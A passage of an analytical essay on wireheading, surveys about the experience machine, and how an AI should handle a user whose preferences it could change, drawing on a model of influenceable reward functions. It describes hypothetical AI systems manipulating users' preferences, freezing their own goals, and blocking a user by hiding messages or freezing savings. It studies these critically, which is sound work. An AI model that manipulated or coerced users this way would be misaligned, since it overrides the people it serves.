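People's choices depend partly on how much pleasure is at stake. When Boris would be equally happy in reality and in the machine, nine people in ten choose reality for him, but fewer than half do when the machine would make him much happier. De Brigard's students also chose reality far more often when it meant life in Monaco than when it meant prison. Rowland concludes that many people value both pleasure and reality and will give up some of one for enough of the other.

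The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Rowland's survey badly flawed because he didn't let people say that Boris's two lives were equally good, the answer a hedonist would give. Rowland replies that he asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 who chose reality thought it made no difference. That answers much of the criticism. But someone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters may as well choose it if they give up nothing by doing so. The 90% may therefore include people who care about reality very little.

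Relationships also affect whether people refuse. In Weijers's later survey, refusals fell by 26 percentage points when family and friends were no longer available in real life. Many people who say they want reality may mean they want to stay with the people they know. This could also explain some of De Brigard's results, since his students would have had to leave everyone they knew in the machine to go to Monaco.

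Status quo bias itself seems to have a smaller effect. Weijers broke down the difference in refusals between Nozick's story and Boris's. Removing details that might put people off for irrelevant reasons reduced refusals by about 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger by 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between machine and reality by another 12. Asking about a stranger may also weaken status quo bias, so the bias could account for up to 24 points. Most people refused Nozick's offer, and at least half of those who did would still have refused without the bias.

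These samples are small. Twelve of De Brigard's 24 students chose Monaco, a result with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The vote on Boris's happier life in the machine could also reflect an even split. Both researchers mainly questioned students at English-speaking universities, although Weijers's later survey and Rowland's used wider online samples.

*The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2018) found that philosophers' answers to different versions of the thought experiment were only slightly more consistent than other people's. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others misread the scenario or added to it. Some philosophers said they could not leave a husband or a son, although Nozick had told readers to set such duties aside. Anna's AI should take those duties into account, because her reasons for refusing may well include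 her family.

### Surveys about brain stimulation

People who are willing to take a pill may still refuse an electrode implanted in their brain. Furrer, Shen and Lázaro-Muñoz (2025) surveyed 1,052 Americans about four technologies for treating disorders of mood, movement and memory. The participants considered deep brain stimulation, which requires surgery, the most invasive and the riskiest. Methods that need no surgery also make people nervous. *A Fear of the Unknown* (Beaumont, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 145 people about weak currents applied through the scalp, and found apprehension and misconceptions about safety.

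Both surveys concern medicine or research, and neither asked healthy people whether they would accept stimulation for pleasure alone. But they suggest that many people would turn down Anna's clinic because they fear brain surgery, whatever they think of pleasure. If Anna objects only to having her skull drilled, predicting that she will refuse the operation doesn't show whether she would take a safe pill with the same effect.

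People may also want different things for themselves than for others. *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair with brain stimulation* (Medaglia, 2018) surveyed 894 people and found them more willing to use brain stimulation to repair other people's minds than their own. Earlier research that Löhr discusses found that some people who refuse the experience machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it. An AI that asked Anna what she would recommend to a friend might therefore get a "yes" even if she would never accept the implant herself.

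### The hedonist case

Hedonism about well-being is the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. For decades, philosophers treated the experience machine as a decisive objection to this view, but the surveys have weakened that objection. Stevenson (2018) writes in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that hedonists now argue there is no widespread preference for reality that their theory has to explain away.

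Several explanations have been proposed for the remaining refusals. People may imagine faults and side effects that the thought experiment rules out. They may also find it hard to separate what is good for them from what is right, and entering the machine looks selfish. Matthew Silverstein argued that all human desires form through pleasure, which would include a preference for reality. People may therefore refuse because the thought of plugging in distresses them, much as some people avoid a dentist who would spare them worse pain later. De Brigard's later *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) cites risk aversion as well as status quo bias.

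Some hedonists apply this argument to wireheading. They argue that curiosity and ambition feel important because, for most of history, people had to explore and master their surroundings to survive. If a superintelligence kept everybody safe, people would need those activities only for enjoyment, which the superintelligence could produce directly. On this view, the horror people feel at wireheading is a useful emotion that they would then no longer need.

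Another argument is that critics picture a bad kind of wireheading. BLTC Research (1999, since updated), the group around the philosopher David Pearce, complains that discussions rely on stereotypes, such as a drugged and stagnant society or Olds's rats pressing a lever until they die. According to a summary on the PrivacyTools wiki, Pearce instead hopes for lasting and varied well-being that makes people more curious, intelligent and sympathetic.

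*Wireheading Done Right* tries to work out such a design, starting with why existing methods fail. Drugs that cause euphoria work less well with repeated use and leave people feeling worse when they stop. Electrodes seem to avoid both problems, but the animals and some of the people who have them neglect everything else. Even a device without these faults could narrow someone's life if it produced only one kind of pleasure. A person who was always excited, for instance, might stop caring about next year.

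The proposed solution is to alternate three kinds of euphoria: the excitement of starting something, the elation of a profound idea, and the calm of deep rest. When a person has had enough of one, they respond to it less and feel the next more easily. The essay describes an imaginary couple, Link and Leona, who work with great energy in the morning, have strange and creative thoughts in the afternoon, and relax blissfully at night. They always feel wonderful but never crave the state they are in, so they can keep learning and earning a living.

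Nobody has built anything like this, and according to the essay, the research would cost billions of dollars. Still, the essay shows that wireheading need not mean sitting motionless in a corner. If Anna refuses only because she fears becoming useless to her friends and employer, this version removes her objection. Someone who wants her feelings to fit what happens to her would still have a reason to refuse, because Link and Leona's moods follow the clock. They would presumably wake up full of zest even on the morning of a friend's funeral.

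### What defenders of refusal reply

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills would replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would not take them. Stock answered that the pills would be far more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky granted that too and said he would make sure never to take them.

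Stock and Yudkowsky agreed about the facts. Stock assumed that people do science for the enjoyment, but Yudkowsky also wanted the discoveries. Yudkowsky denies that every human desire reduces to a desire for happiness.

A hedonist might answer that Yudkowsky's only evidence that he values discovery is that the thought of it feels good, so he might as well have the feeling without the work. But a feeling can show someone what they value without being the thing they value. A woman hanging from a cliff may experience her wish for rescue as anticipation of the relief it would bring, but she would still refuse a drug that gave her that relief while she fell.

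One supporter of wireheading came to a similar conclusion in *Natural wireheadings*, an online discussion. This commenter had traced all their enjoyment of films, music and programming to a few basic sensations and saw no reason not to maximise them directly. Then they imagined being an AI that can edit its own code. One part of the program scores the available actions, and another picks the action with the highest score. The AI could add a dummy action so that the second part always has an option with a perfect score. But the scores are supposed to reflect what the actions achieve, and the dummy achieves nothing. The commenter decided they had been identifying with the part that picks and ignoring the part that scores, and withdrew their support for wireheading until they understood the question better.

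### Whether Anna can be wrong about what she wants

Kaj Sotala argues more generally, in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, that no argument can show that people are wrong about what they want. People sometimes say that Anna must be mistaken in refusing the implant, because she would want it once she had it. Sotala replies that she might not, since people can like something without wanting it. A surgeon could in principle wirehead someone so that she enjoyed every minute and still wished it would stop. And if the operation did make Anna want the implant, that would show only that surgery can change what people want.

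He later corrected his account of the argument he was answering, which came from Wei Dai, another participant in the debate. Wei Dai had suggested something subtler, that an AI might tell people they would prefer wireheading if they knew what it felt like. Their refusal would then seem to come from ignorance, which extrapolation is supposed to correct.

A commenter replying to Sotala gave an example that supports Wei Dai. Somebody doesn't want to try sushi, but a friend talks them into it and they enjoy it from then on. It seems natural to say that they were mistaken about sushi. The same reasoning would suggest that Anna was mistaken if she doesn't want the implant, then tries it and never gives it up. But the commenter thought the cases differed, and compared wireheading to force-feeding beef to a committed vegetarian, who then likes it so much that he can't stop eating it. The vegetarian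 may have been wrong about how beef tastes, but he had refused it for other reasons.

So the AI should find out what Anna's refusal depends on. If she says that constant pleasure would soon become boring, she is making a prediction that the clinic's results could disprove. If she refuses because she wants her happiness to come from her work and friends, her reason would still hold even if she knew exactly how the implant feels.

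Sotala's general claim is too strong, however, because people can misjudge what they want even when they have all the relevant facts. The commenter in *Natural wireheadings*, for example, had opposed a life of pure bliss a couple of months before the discussion, then came to support it, and later withdrew that support. They changed their mind each time by reasoning about their own motives, not by learning anything new about brains. Anna might likewise hold a view that depends on a bad argument and drop it when she notices the flaw. In that sense her preference can be mistaken even if she has all the facts, and an AI may fairly point out the flaw.

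The AI can also test whether Anna is merely attached to the familiar. It could ask whether she would have such an implant removed if she learned that she had carried it since childhood and that it explained her cheerful temperament. If she would keep it, she may just dislike change. That isn't necessarily an error, because a person who leaves one life for another abandons friendships and unfinished plans, which are reasonable things to care about. The AI could then ask her to imagine that she would keep these either way. If she still refuses the implant, attachment to them doesn't explain her refusal.

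If Anna has dealt with all this and still refuses, she could only be mistaken about what is good for her, and whether she is depends on which theory of well-being is right. According to hedonism, she is giving up something valuable for nothing. Other philosophers hold that people's lives go well when they get what they desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes Fred Feldman's example of Stoicus, a philosopher who wants peace and quiet and no sensory pleasure. He gets what he wants, and his life seems to go well. If Anna resembles Stoicus, the implant would give her a lot of pleasure she doesn't want.

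The same theory implies that people who do want the experience machine would be better off inside it. Nozick disagrees. He thinks contact with reality is important whether or not anyone desires it, so by his standard someone who calmly chooses the machine makes a mistake. An AI would be imposing a theory on Anna if it overrode her refusal on hedonist grounds, or a calm acceptance on Nozick's. Neither choice would be an error like that of Fred, who would thank anyone for telling him where the diamond was.

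### What the figures reveal about Anna

Excluding the reversed cases, the share of people who refused ranges from 32% to 90% across the surveys. If Anna's AI knew only these figures, it could reasonably expect that she might refuse, but it couldn't tell how likely that was, because the offers in the surveys all differ from the clinic's.

Information about Anna herself would help, though personality traits may not help much. In Weijers's later survey, people were more likely to accept the machine if they were interested in virtual reality, had felt depressed during the past week, or disliked ambiguity and disagreement. The odds of refusing fell by about 42% with each step up the depression scale, which would lower a 58% chance of refusing to about 44%. Weijers warns that he tested many traits and did not correct for the chance that some would seem important by luck. In the version where family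 and friends had gone into machines too, depression and interest in virtual reality no longer predicted the answer.

Asking Anna is far more informative. Suppose that her calm answer matches her considered wish nine times out of ten. This figure is invented, but it shows how much one conversation can outweigh the surveys:

| Chance of acceptance before asking | After she says yes | After she says no |
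|---|---|---|
| 16% (Nozick's original wording) | 63% | 2% |
| 42% (permanent machine for one person) | 87% | 7% |
| 68% (family and friends also plugged in) | 95% | 19% |

If she says "no", the AI should expect her to keep refusing, regardless of which survey it started with. If she says "yes", the AI should think that she probably wants the implant, but how confident it should be still depends heavily on the survey. A 63% chance that she wants it leaves more than one chance in three that an irreversible operation would go against her considered wish.

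The surveys are more useful for deciding what to ask, because people's answers depend on how happy they already are, who would share their new life, whether they trust the technology, and whether they are choosing for themselves. Anna's AI can raise each of these with her. It should also avoid describing the implant in a way that steers her toward the answer it expects, since a change of wording can switch the majority from refusing the machine to accepting it.

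### Why a general ban and a general offer would each wrong some people

If a company that builds assistants like Anna's forbade them to arrange wireheading for anyone, it would wrong the minority who want it and would still want it after any amount of thought, because they would have to live by other people's idea of a good life. The company might prefer the ban because it is one rule for everybody, and the surveys suggest that most people refuse Nozick's machine.

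A ban would most hurt people in severe and lasting pain. Nozick did not ask whether the experience machine was better than torture, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that someone with chronic pain or depression could reasonably want to plug in. *On Wireheading* argues that direct stimulation of the reward system is a neglected way to relieve extreme suffering. The medical evidence is too poor to show that it would work, but a ban based on what students who are not in such pain say about the machine would be a bad reason not to study it.

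Suppose instead that the company tells its assistants to offer the implant to everyone and book it for anyone who says yes. Suppose also that, of every 1,000 users, 400 would want it on reflection and 600 would not. If one in twenty of those 600 accepts during a bad week, 30 people will have an operation they would have rejected on reflection. The offer would also burden some of the people who turn it down. Someone afraid of giving in may not want an assistant that can book the operation at any hour, just as some smokers in the Philippines paid to make smoking more costly for themselves.

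With these invented figures, the ban fails 400 people and the offer fails at least 30, but the numbers don't show which rule is worse. The company can lift a ban next year, but the 30 cannot get their former lives back. User feedback would make the offer look better than it is, because many of the 400 would complain about the ban, while the 30 would say they were very satisfied if their implants worked as intended.

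## Choosing between the person before and the person after

People who say they are satisfied with their implants may be judging by values the implants gave them. So when an action would change Anna, her AI has to decide whether to go by her judgement before the change or after it.

### A model in which the AI changes what people want

Most methods for training an AI on human preferences treat those preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops that assumption. In its opening example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might instead learn to soothe her worries about her health until she eats fast food without guilt. Alice would then be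 truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices. In the standard version, the AI takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Their model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>, and the AI's action can change θ as well as the world. The same step can therefore have a different score for each cognitive state. When no policy is best by all of these reward functions, the problem is "normatively ambiguous".

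For example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob now gives a score of 10 to being left alone and −100 to being shown the theories, even for times when he would already believe them. If he came to believe them, he would give −100 to being left alone and 100 to being shown the theories.

Most readers will side with the first Bob. But Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired on her sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is full of energy and wants the nudges. Many people would side with the later Diana. A formula that uses only the scores and the effects of each action must treat the two cases alike, so it can't match both intuitions.

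### Anna's ten years, scored three ways

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the implant, Anna values a year of ordinary life at 6 and a year with the implant at −4. Afterwards, she values them at 0 and 10. The implant takes a year to change her values, so she judges the first implanted year by her old ones. Over ten years, the totals are:

| Who scores the years | Ordinary life | Life with the implant |
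|---|---|---|
| Anna as she is in each year | 60 | −4 + (9 × 10) = 86 |
| Anna as she is at the start | 60 | 10 × −4 = −40 |
| Anna as she is at the end | 60 | 10 × 10 = 100 |

Ordinary life always scores 60 because Anna keeps her old values if she never has the operation. The last row therefore compares how two different Annas would each rate the life she had, looking back.

Carroll and colleagues use the term *real-time reward* for scoring each year by the person as they are that year. This method permits any change of values that raises later scores enough to make up for earlier losses, though it seems fair to let the person having the experience score it. Anna's implant makes up for its losses in the fourth year. Over three years, ordinary life scores 18 and life with the implant scores 16, but over four years the totals are 24 and 26. An AI could therefore refuse or book the operation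 depending only on how far ahead it plans. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of values, an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about if life after it can achieve a higher average score than any life without it.

Real-time reward can favour a change that the person opposes both before and after it happens. Suppose someone scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, they score them at 25 and 20. They would always rather be left alone, but the AI keeps them in the influenced state because every score is 20 points higher there.

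Letting Anna change her −4 to −100 if she really dreads the implant would not fix the method. The implanted Anna could then raise her 10 to 50, and neither would have a reason to stop.

*Initial reward* scores everything by the values the person had at the start, which blocks Anna's implant. It appears to remove any reason to change her values, since the new ones would never count. But it can also trap people. If the AI first learned Anna's preferences when she already had the implant, it would try to keep her that way, even if she recovered her old values and wanted it removed.

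An AI optimizing for a person's initial reward can also end up changing that person's values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. Once he becomes one, he dislikes the life. An AI serving his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him at it, even though he now scores every further step at −10.

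*Final reward* goes by what the person wants at the end, which is reasonable because people often judge better in hindsight. It gives the AI the most freedom to influence them, because their earlier objections don't count. With Bob, a single step is enough to make converting him the best policy. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because raters judge a reply after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or misled them.

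### Five other objectives

*Natural shifts reward* uses the values a person would have had if the AI had done nothing. It allows for ordinary growth, and it protects Anna if she would otherwise have kept her values. But if she would have gone to the clinic on her own, the AI would score both lives from the second year on by the values of someone with the implant. Ordinary life would get 6 points for the first year and none for the other nine, against 86 for the implant, so the AI would book the operation. The objective also gives the AI no reason to help people develop better values than they would have had anyway.

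*Constrained real-time reward* permits only actions that leave the person's values developing just as they would have without the AI. Within that limit, the AI maximises each year's score, judged by the values the person holds that year. This rule forbids the implant, but it would also forbid a piano teacher from getting Anna to love practising. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, it leaves the AI with nothing to do.

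An AI with a *myopic reward* looks only one step ahead. It refuses the implant, because Anna scores the first year at −4 with the implant and 6 without it. But it keeps an implant already in place, because by then she scores the next year at 10 with it and 0 without it. Such an AI can still do harm through influence. For example, it might choose a misleading headline that wins a click today but loses the reader's trust tomorrow, a loss that a system with a longer view would take into account. If the novelty of the implant made its first year worth 7 to Anna, a myopic AI would choose the implant without considering the other nine years.

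With *privileged reward*, the designers choose one set of values, such as extrapolated wishes, as the correct standard and use it throughout. The result is fine if they choose well, but the objective doesn't tell them how to choose. It can also lead to Derek's problem if they choose his original ambition.

The last objective, *ParetoUD*, lets the AI follow a policy only if every version of the person who could come to exist would rate it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one for which no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who can't decide whether to be a cook or a teacher. Taylor would rate staying undecided as the worst outcome whether undecided, a cook or a teacher, so the AI may encourage either career. The rule also avoids comparing one version's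 scores with another's.

The rule protects whichever condition the AI finds Anna in. It blocks the implant if she doesn't have one, since she now rates getting it at −40 and going without it at 60. But suppose she already has one, and removing it would restore her old values. The rule would then block the removal, because she would rate the next ten years at 100 if the AI does nothing and 0 if it arranges the removal.

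Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks causing influence that people don't really want or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples have only a few states and made-up scores, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The AI's task is also easier in these examples because it knows every reward function in advance. A real assistant would have to learn what Anna values now and guess what she would value later.

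### The time-inconsistency problem

A similar problem arises for an AI that serves a whole population. Preference utilitarians hold that morality is about satisfying people's preferences. In 2007, a member of an online forum asked whether it would be easier to change those preferences than to change the universe to fit them. Wei Dai (2010) worked out what this would mean for a superintelligent AI in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*.

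An AI that adds up the satisfaction of everyone who exists at any point in history might kill everyone alive and create people who are easier to please, or persuade existing people to like things as they are. If it instead counts only the people alive when it makes each decision, it no longer gains by creating contented replacements. But its goal then changes whenever somebody is born or dies. An AI that can edit its own program would foresee this and could best serve its current goal by freezing the list of people it counts, so the people alive at that moment would determine the entire future.

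Anna's AI would face the same choice if it always served her as she is at the time. It would refuse the implant today, but it could foresee that if somebody else fitted her with one, it would start defending the implant. To serve today's Anna fully, it should commit itself now to having any such implant removed. By the same reasoning, it should resist her losing interest in her career and moving to the country, if the thought of that life appals her now. By editing its own goals in this way, the AI would fall into the trap of initial reward.

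In a reply to *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, Mitchell Porter argued that only a badly programmed AI would freeze its goal, because a goal that changes over time and a frozen one are different goals. He is right if the AI scores each future choice by the goal it will have at that time. But if it scores the whole future by its current goal, it would freeze that goal, as Wei Dai concluded.

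Another commenter accepted the frozen list, because people alive today care about those who come later. Anna could likewise want her future self to be free to change, and an AI serving her present values would have to respect that. She would still need to tell the AI which changes she means, since she presumably doesn't want to allow every change a clinic could arrange.

Wei Dai also considered the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion to include past, future and merely possible people, but noted that somebody would have to decide how much weight each gets. Giving equal weight to every conceivable set of preferences achieves nothing, because each has an exact opposite that cancels it out.

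### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul questions whether there is any rational way to make such decisions. A transformative experience teaches a person something they couldn't have learned without having it, and changes what they care about. Becoming a parent is the usual example. Carroll and colleagues report that Paul's 2014 work denies that decisions that change the self have any rational basis. Paul built partly on Edna Ullmann-Margalit's argument that a big decision can change the basis on which the person would judge it.

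Anna's implant raises both difficulties, but the lack of knowledge seems less serious. If thousands of people already had implants and nearly all of them were delighted, she could predict her own verdict fairly well without knowing how the implant feels. A short trial could also let her learn how it feels, as long as it didn't change her values. But she still wouldn't know how much her later verdict should matter to her now. If Paul is right, the AI can't resolve this by gathering more facts or running better simulations, though it can make sure Anna has her facts right.

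### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew is more hopeful in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He proposes that people choose by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves, and compares this to deciding on behalf of a group. Someone deciding whether to have a child will affect their future selves, so they seem to owe those selves some consideration, though they may be allowed to give their current values somewhat more weight. Their past selves may also have made sacrifices to get them where they are, which perhaps gives those selves a claim too.

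For Anna, let *w* be the share of the weight that goes to selves with her original values. Those selves score ten years with the implant at −40, and the later ones score it at 100:

- ordinary life = 60
- implant = −40*w* + 100(1 − *w*) = 100 − 140*w*

She should refuse if *w* is more than 2/7, or about 29%. If each of the ten years counts equally, only the first counts toward her original values, so *w* is 0.1 and the implant scores 86, the same as with real-time reward. But if her past years also count, three of them are enough to change the result. Four of the thirteen years then count toward her original values, and the implant scores about 57. If she plans for thirty years instead of ten, changing the result takes eleven past years.

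Pettigrew's method at least makes Anna's choice of weights explicit, and it lets her give her future self some weight without letting that self decide everything. Carroll and colleagues consider it a significant step forward, though they note that Paul was not convinced. They also doubt that weights and values are so easy to separate, because Anna's current scores may already reflect how much she cares about her future self. And if people choose new weights at every decision, their plans may become inconsistent. Anna might give her present self extra weight and refuse the implant, but if she somehow got one, she could then give extra weight to her new present self and keep it.

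The average also depends on the selves scoring their lives on the same scale. Suppose the implant were stronger, and the later Anna valued each year at 100 instead of 10. Her original values would then need more than 90% of the weight to prevent the operation. A manufacturer could therefore override almost any objection by making the implant stronger. The average also doesn't distinguish values Anna has grown into from values somebody has installed.

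A simpler approach is to check whether the person approves. Paul and Cass Sunstein have proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged judge afterwards that they are better off. The implant easily passes this test. According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew objected in 2022 that a manipulative nudge may also change that judgement. He suggested asking whether people approve both before and after. Anna's implant fails because she disapproves of it beforehand, but a clinic might get round this by selling it in stages.

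### A series of small, welcome improvements

Wireheading has no sharp boundary. Most people would accept a treatment that made them slightly more cheerful, and another slight improvement might then look equally attractive. Someone could welcome every step and end up with a full implant that they would have refused at the start. LauraABJ, a commenter replying to Wei Dai, feared something like this. She pointed out that a heroin addict prefers heroin to ordinary life while the addiction lasts, and argued that an AI that kept maximising people's changing preferences would soon have everyone wireheaded.

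Suppose the clinic sells Anna's implant as ten upgrades. Each makes her a little happier and a little less interested in everything else, and shifts her values to match. Whatever number she has, she would like exactly one more. If she has *k* upgrades, she scores a year of life with *j* upgrades as:

6.125 − (*j* − *k* − 1)²/8

At each stage, her current life scores 6 and the next upgrade 6.125, so she accepts. Once she has it, her new life scores 6 and going back would score 5.625, so she is glad. She approves of all ten upgrades before and after, and each passes Pettigrew's test. But Anna with no upgrades scores the final result like this:

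| Upgrades | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score by her original values | 6 | 6.125 | 6 | 5.625 | 4.125 | −4 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses how choices that each seem to serve a person's concerns can together serve them badly, as in self-destructive addiction. Anna's case is more complicated because her concerns also change along the way.

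Some people use the argument to defend wireheading, suggesting that if Anna would welcome every step, her refusal of the whole must be a prejudice. But the Anna who approves of the tenth upgrade already has nine, so her approval doesn't show that the original Anna was wrong. The argument doesn't show that the result is bad either. Few adults think they should have stayed children, though they may have grown by small, welcome steps into a life of offices and early nights that they would have dreaded at eight.

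If the AI always rejects upgrades that would make Anna's life score lower than it did at the start by her original values, she can have at most two. This stops the slide but also rules out growth that she doesn't yet appreciate, which LauraABJ saw as the drawback of any standard based on unaltered people. If the AI instead updated the standard every few years, and Anna could add two upgrades each time, she would have all ten after five rounds.

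The AI could also describe the whole series before Anna buys the first upgrade, including how many upgrades previous customers went on to buy. She might then accept one and say that she never wants ten. That would be a self-binding directive, which raises the question of whether the AI may hold her to it. Another commenter suggested alternating a year of wireheading with a year without it. The year off would give Anna a chance to reconsider, but only if her old values returned when the device was off.

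The slide may also be less likely than it looks. A commenter called mattnewport predicted that people who could edit their own preferences would mostly move them away from wireheading, since there are far more books about resisting temptation than about learning to be content with being fat or poor. This is weak evidence of what people would do with a device that worked instantly. The phone experiment is somewhat better evidence, because most people who were offered limits used them. But they chose those limits before the temptation arrived, whereas each of Anna's upgrades would change how much she wanted a limit.

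### Budgets for changing someone's preferences

If approval of each step isn't enough, an AI might need a limit on how far it can shift a person's values in total. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose one in a workshop paper. They argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want and that designers should regulate this influence. They describe preferences as having layers, from passing urges through practical goals and personal identity to lasting values, and suggest five constraints:

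- **Inner coherence:** the AI should not cause too much conflict between a person's layers of preference.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of the period, the person should not strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences should stay within a set distance of where they would have been under some comparison policy, such as minimal intervention.
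- **Epistemic integrity:** the AI should not make the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the AI is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Anna's implant could satisfy three of these. The clinic's brochure is accurate, so her beliefs are sound. After ten years she endorses what happened, and that is enough because Kanwal and Tran use the person's final preferences for this test, as final reward does. If the implant makes every layer of her preferences favour its electric current, she may also have less inner conflict than ever. Empowerment counts against an irreversible operation, but only while the AI is unsure what Anna wants. Her protection therefore depends mostly on bounded influence.

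Under that constraint, the AI measures at each step the gap between the person's expected preferences and what those preferences would have been under the comparison policy. The total of these gaps must stay within a set limit, and no single gap may exceed a separate maximum. If the gap is the number of upgrades, and Anna adds one a year, the total after ten years is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. One upgrade kept for ten years adds 10 to the total, as much as having ten upgrades for a single year.

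Kanwal and Tran describe the maximum as a limit on the speed of change. But their formula compares Anna with the person she would otherwise have been, not with herself a year earlier, so it limits how much she can differ from that person at any time. This helps their proposal, because a speed limit would allow the whole series of upgrades if she took them slowly enough, whereas a maximum gap of three would stop her at the third.

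They don't specify the size of the budget, how to measure distance or which comparison policy to use. They also admit that a life without intervention is a poor baseline when that life is already going wrong, for instance through addiction. If Tom is likely to go back to heroin without help, an AI that helped him lose his craving would move his preferences far from that baseline. A budget small enough to block Anna's implant might also prevent the AI from helping him.

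Other recent proposals have different gaps. Carroll and colleagues discuss methods that train an AI so that it can't plan to change people's preferences, on the assumption that accidental changes are usually less harmful than planned ones. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed one such method in 2022, found that their simulated recommender system did not appear to meet the conditions for that assumption. Kanwal and Tran object that "full-stack alignment", which aims to keep values consistent from the technology up to the institutions around it, lacks a mechanism for training a system to do so. They also find that research on how people and AI systems adapt to one another is mostly descriptive.

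A limit on distance can't settle which changes are legitimate. Two people might both come to regard pleasure as the only good, one after ten years of reading and argument with friends, the other after ten upgrades. Their preferences would have moved equally far, but many people would object only to the second change. Carroll and colleagues cite Nora Ammann's work on what makes a change of values legitimate, and say that philosophers still disagree about it. Their own model gives Anna no direct way to object to the method of change, because her reward function can score the life she ends up with but not the change in her values.

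## Deciding when to comply, warn, delay or refuse

Suppose Anna's AI has decided which of her selves to listen to and knows what she would want on reflection. It must still choose what to do when she asks for something else. It could book the operation, warn her and then book it, wait a month, or decline to book it. It could also stop her from booking it herself, for instance by hiding the clinic's messages or freezing her savings.

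If the AI declines to help Anna, it interferes with her much less than if it gets in her way, because she can still phone the clinic herself. But the difference shrinks as she hands over more of her life, because an AI that runs her bank account and calendar may become her only practical way of booking anything. Designers who want the AI to be able to refuse without coercing her should make sure she can always act without it.

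### How far paternalism may go

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good. The simplest position is to reject paternalism and honour any request from an adult who knows the relevant facts and harms nobody else. John Stuart Mill defended something close to this in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel them.

Mill thought that if a man starts across an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back. This doesn't really infringe the man's liberty, since he does not want to fall into the river. His mistake is like Fred's about the boxes, but more dangerous. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill thought that others should warn the man and then let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

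Mill also held that the law should not uphold a contract by which a person sells himself into slavery. He argued that we normally leave a person's choices about his own life alone out of respect for his freedom, and this sale gives up all his future freedom. The permanent implant is similar if it leaves Anna unable to want anything else. But a slave's owner can make him act against his will, whereas Anna would be doing exactly what she then wanted. Mill's argument also counts against promises that Anna makes to herself, since an order never to let her have the implant gives up some of her future freedom too.

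The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's exceptions into a general principle in *Harm to Self* (1986). Under this principle, called *soft paternalism*, others may interfere with a person's dangerous choice only when it is substantially involuntary, or when they need time to find out whether it is. Ignorance, compulsion, drunkenness and passing emotion make a choice less voluntary. Feinberg required a choice to be more voluntary when the risk was larger or the harm was harder to undo. Anna's AI could therefore book a haircut after a careless yes, but it would have to examine a request for the implant closely.

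Soft paternalism takes account of the research on craving without requiring the AI to decide whether a life of pleasure is good. But an AI might abuse it by treating the request itself as proof of impairment, on the grounds that nobody in their right mind would want an implant, and so refuse everyone. Designers could guard against this by checking whether someone who sincerely wants the implant can pass the AI's test.

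The third position is to act on the extrapolated wish, even against an informed protest. This leads to the same decision as soft paternalism when ignorance or craving explains Anna's request. The two positions differ if she is calm and well informed now, but the AI predicts that she would reject the implant after ten more years of thought. Feinberg's principle allows her to have it, because falling short of ideal wisdom doesn't make her choice involuntary.

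### The friend and the genie

Yudkowsky expected a friend to defer to Fred's informed disagreement, and he would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. But he didn't think a genie was helping when it gave in to a fatal wish. He said only that "Different precautions apply" to genies and humans.

The rule for friends is based on human failings that an AI may not share. It might predict better than people do, and it needn't have their evolved urge to meddle. But if its maker earned a commission from the clinic, the AI could be a worse judge of Anna's interests than most of her friends.

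A genie also has far more power than a friend. It can cause a disaster that Fred could never have caused alone. That gives it a reason to be more careful about what it helps him do, but not a reason to interfere with what he does by himself. If the genie declines his wish, Fred is no worse off than he was before he found the bottle.

An AI that books Anna's operation is like a friend who drives her to the clinic, because the surgeons do the dangerous part and she could get there by bus. An AI that could rewire her brain overnight would be much more like the genie, so it should require stronger evidence before complying, even if the result would be the same.

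### Whether an offer can do harm

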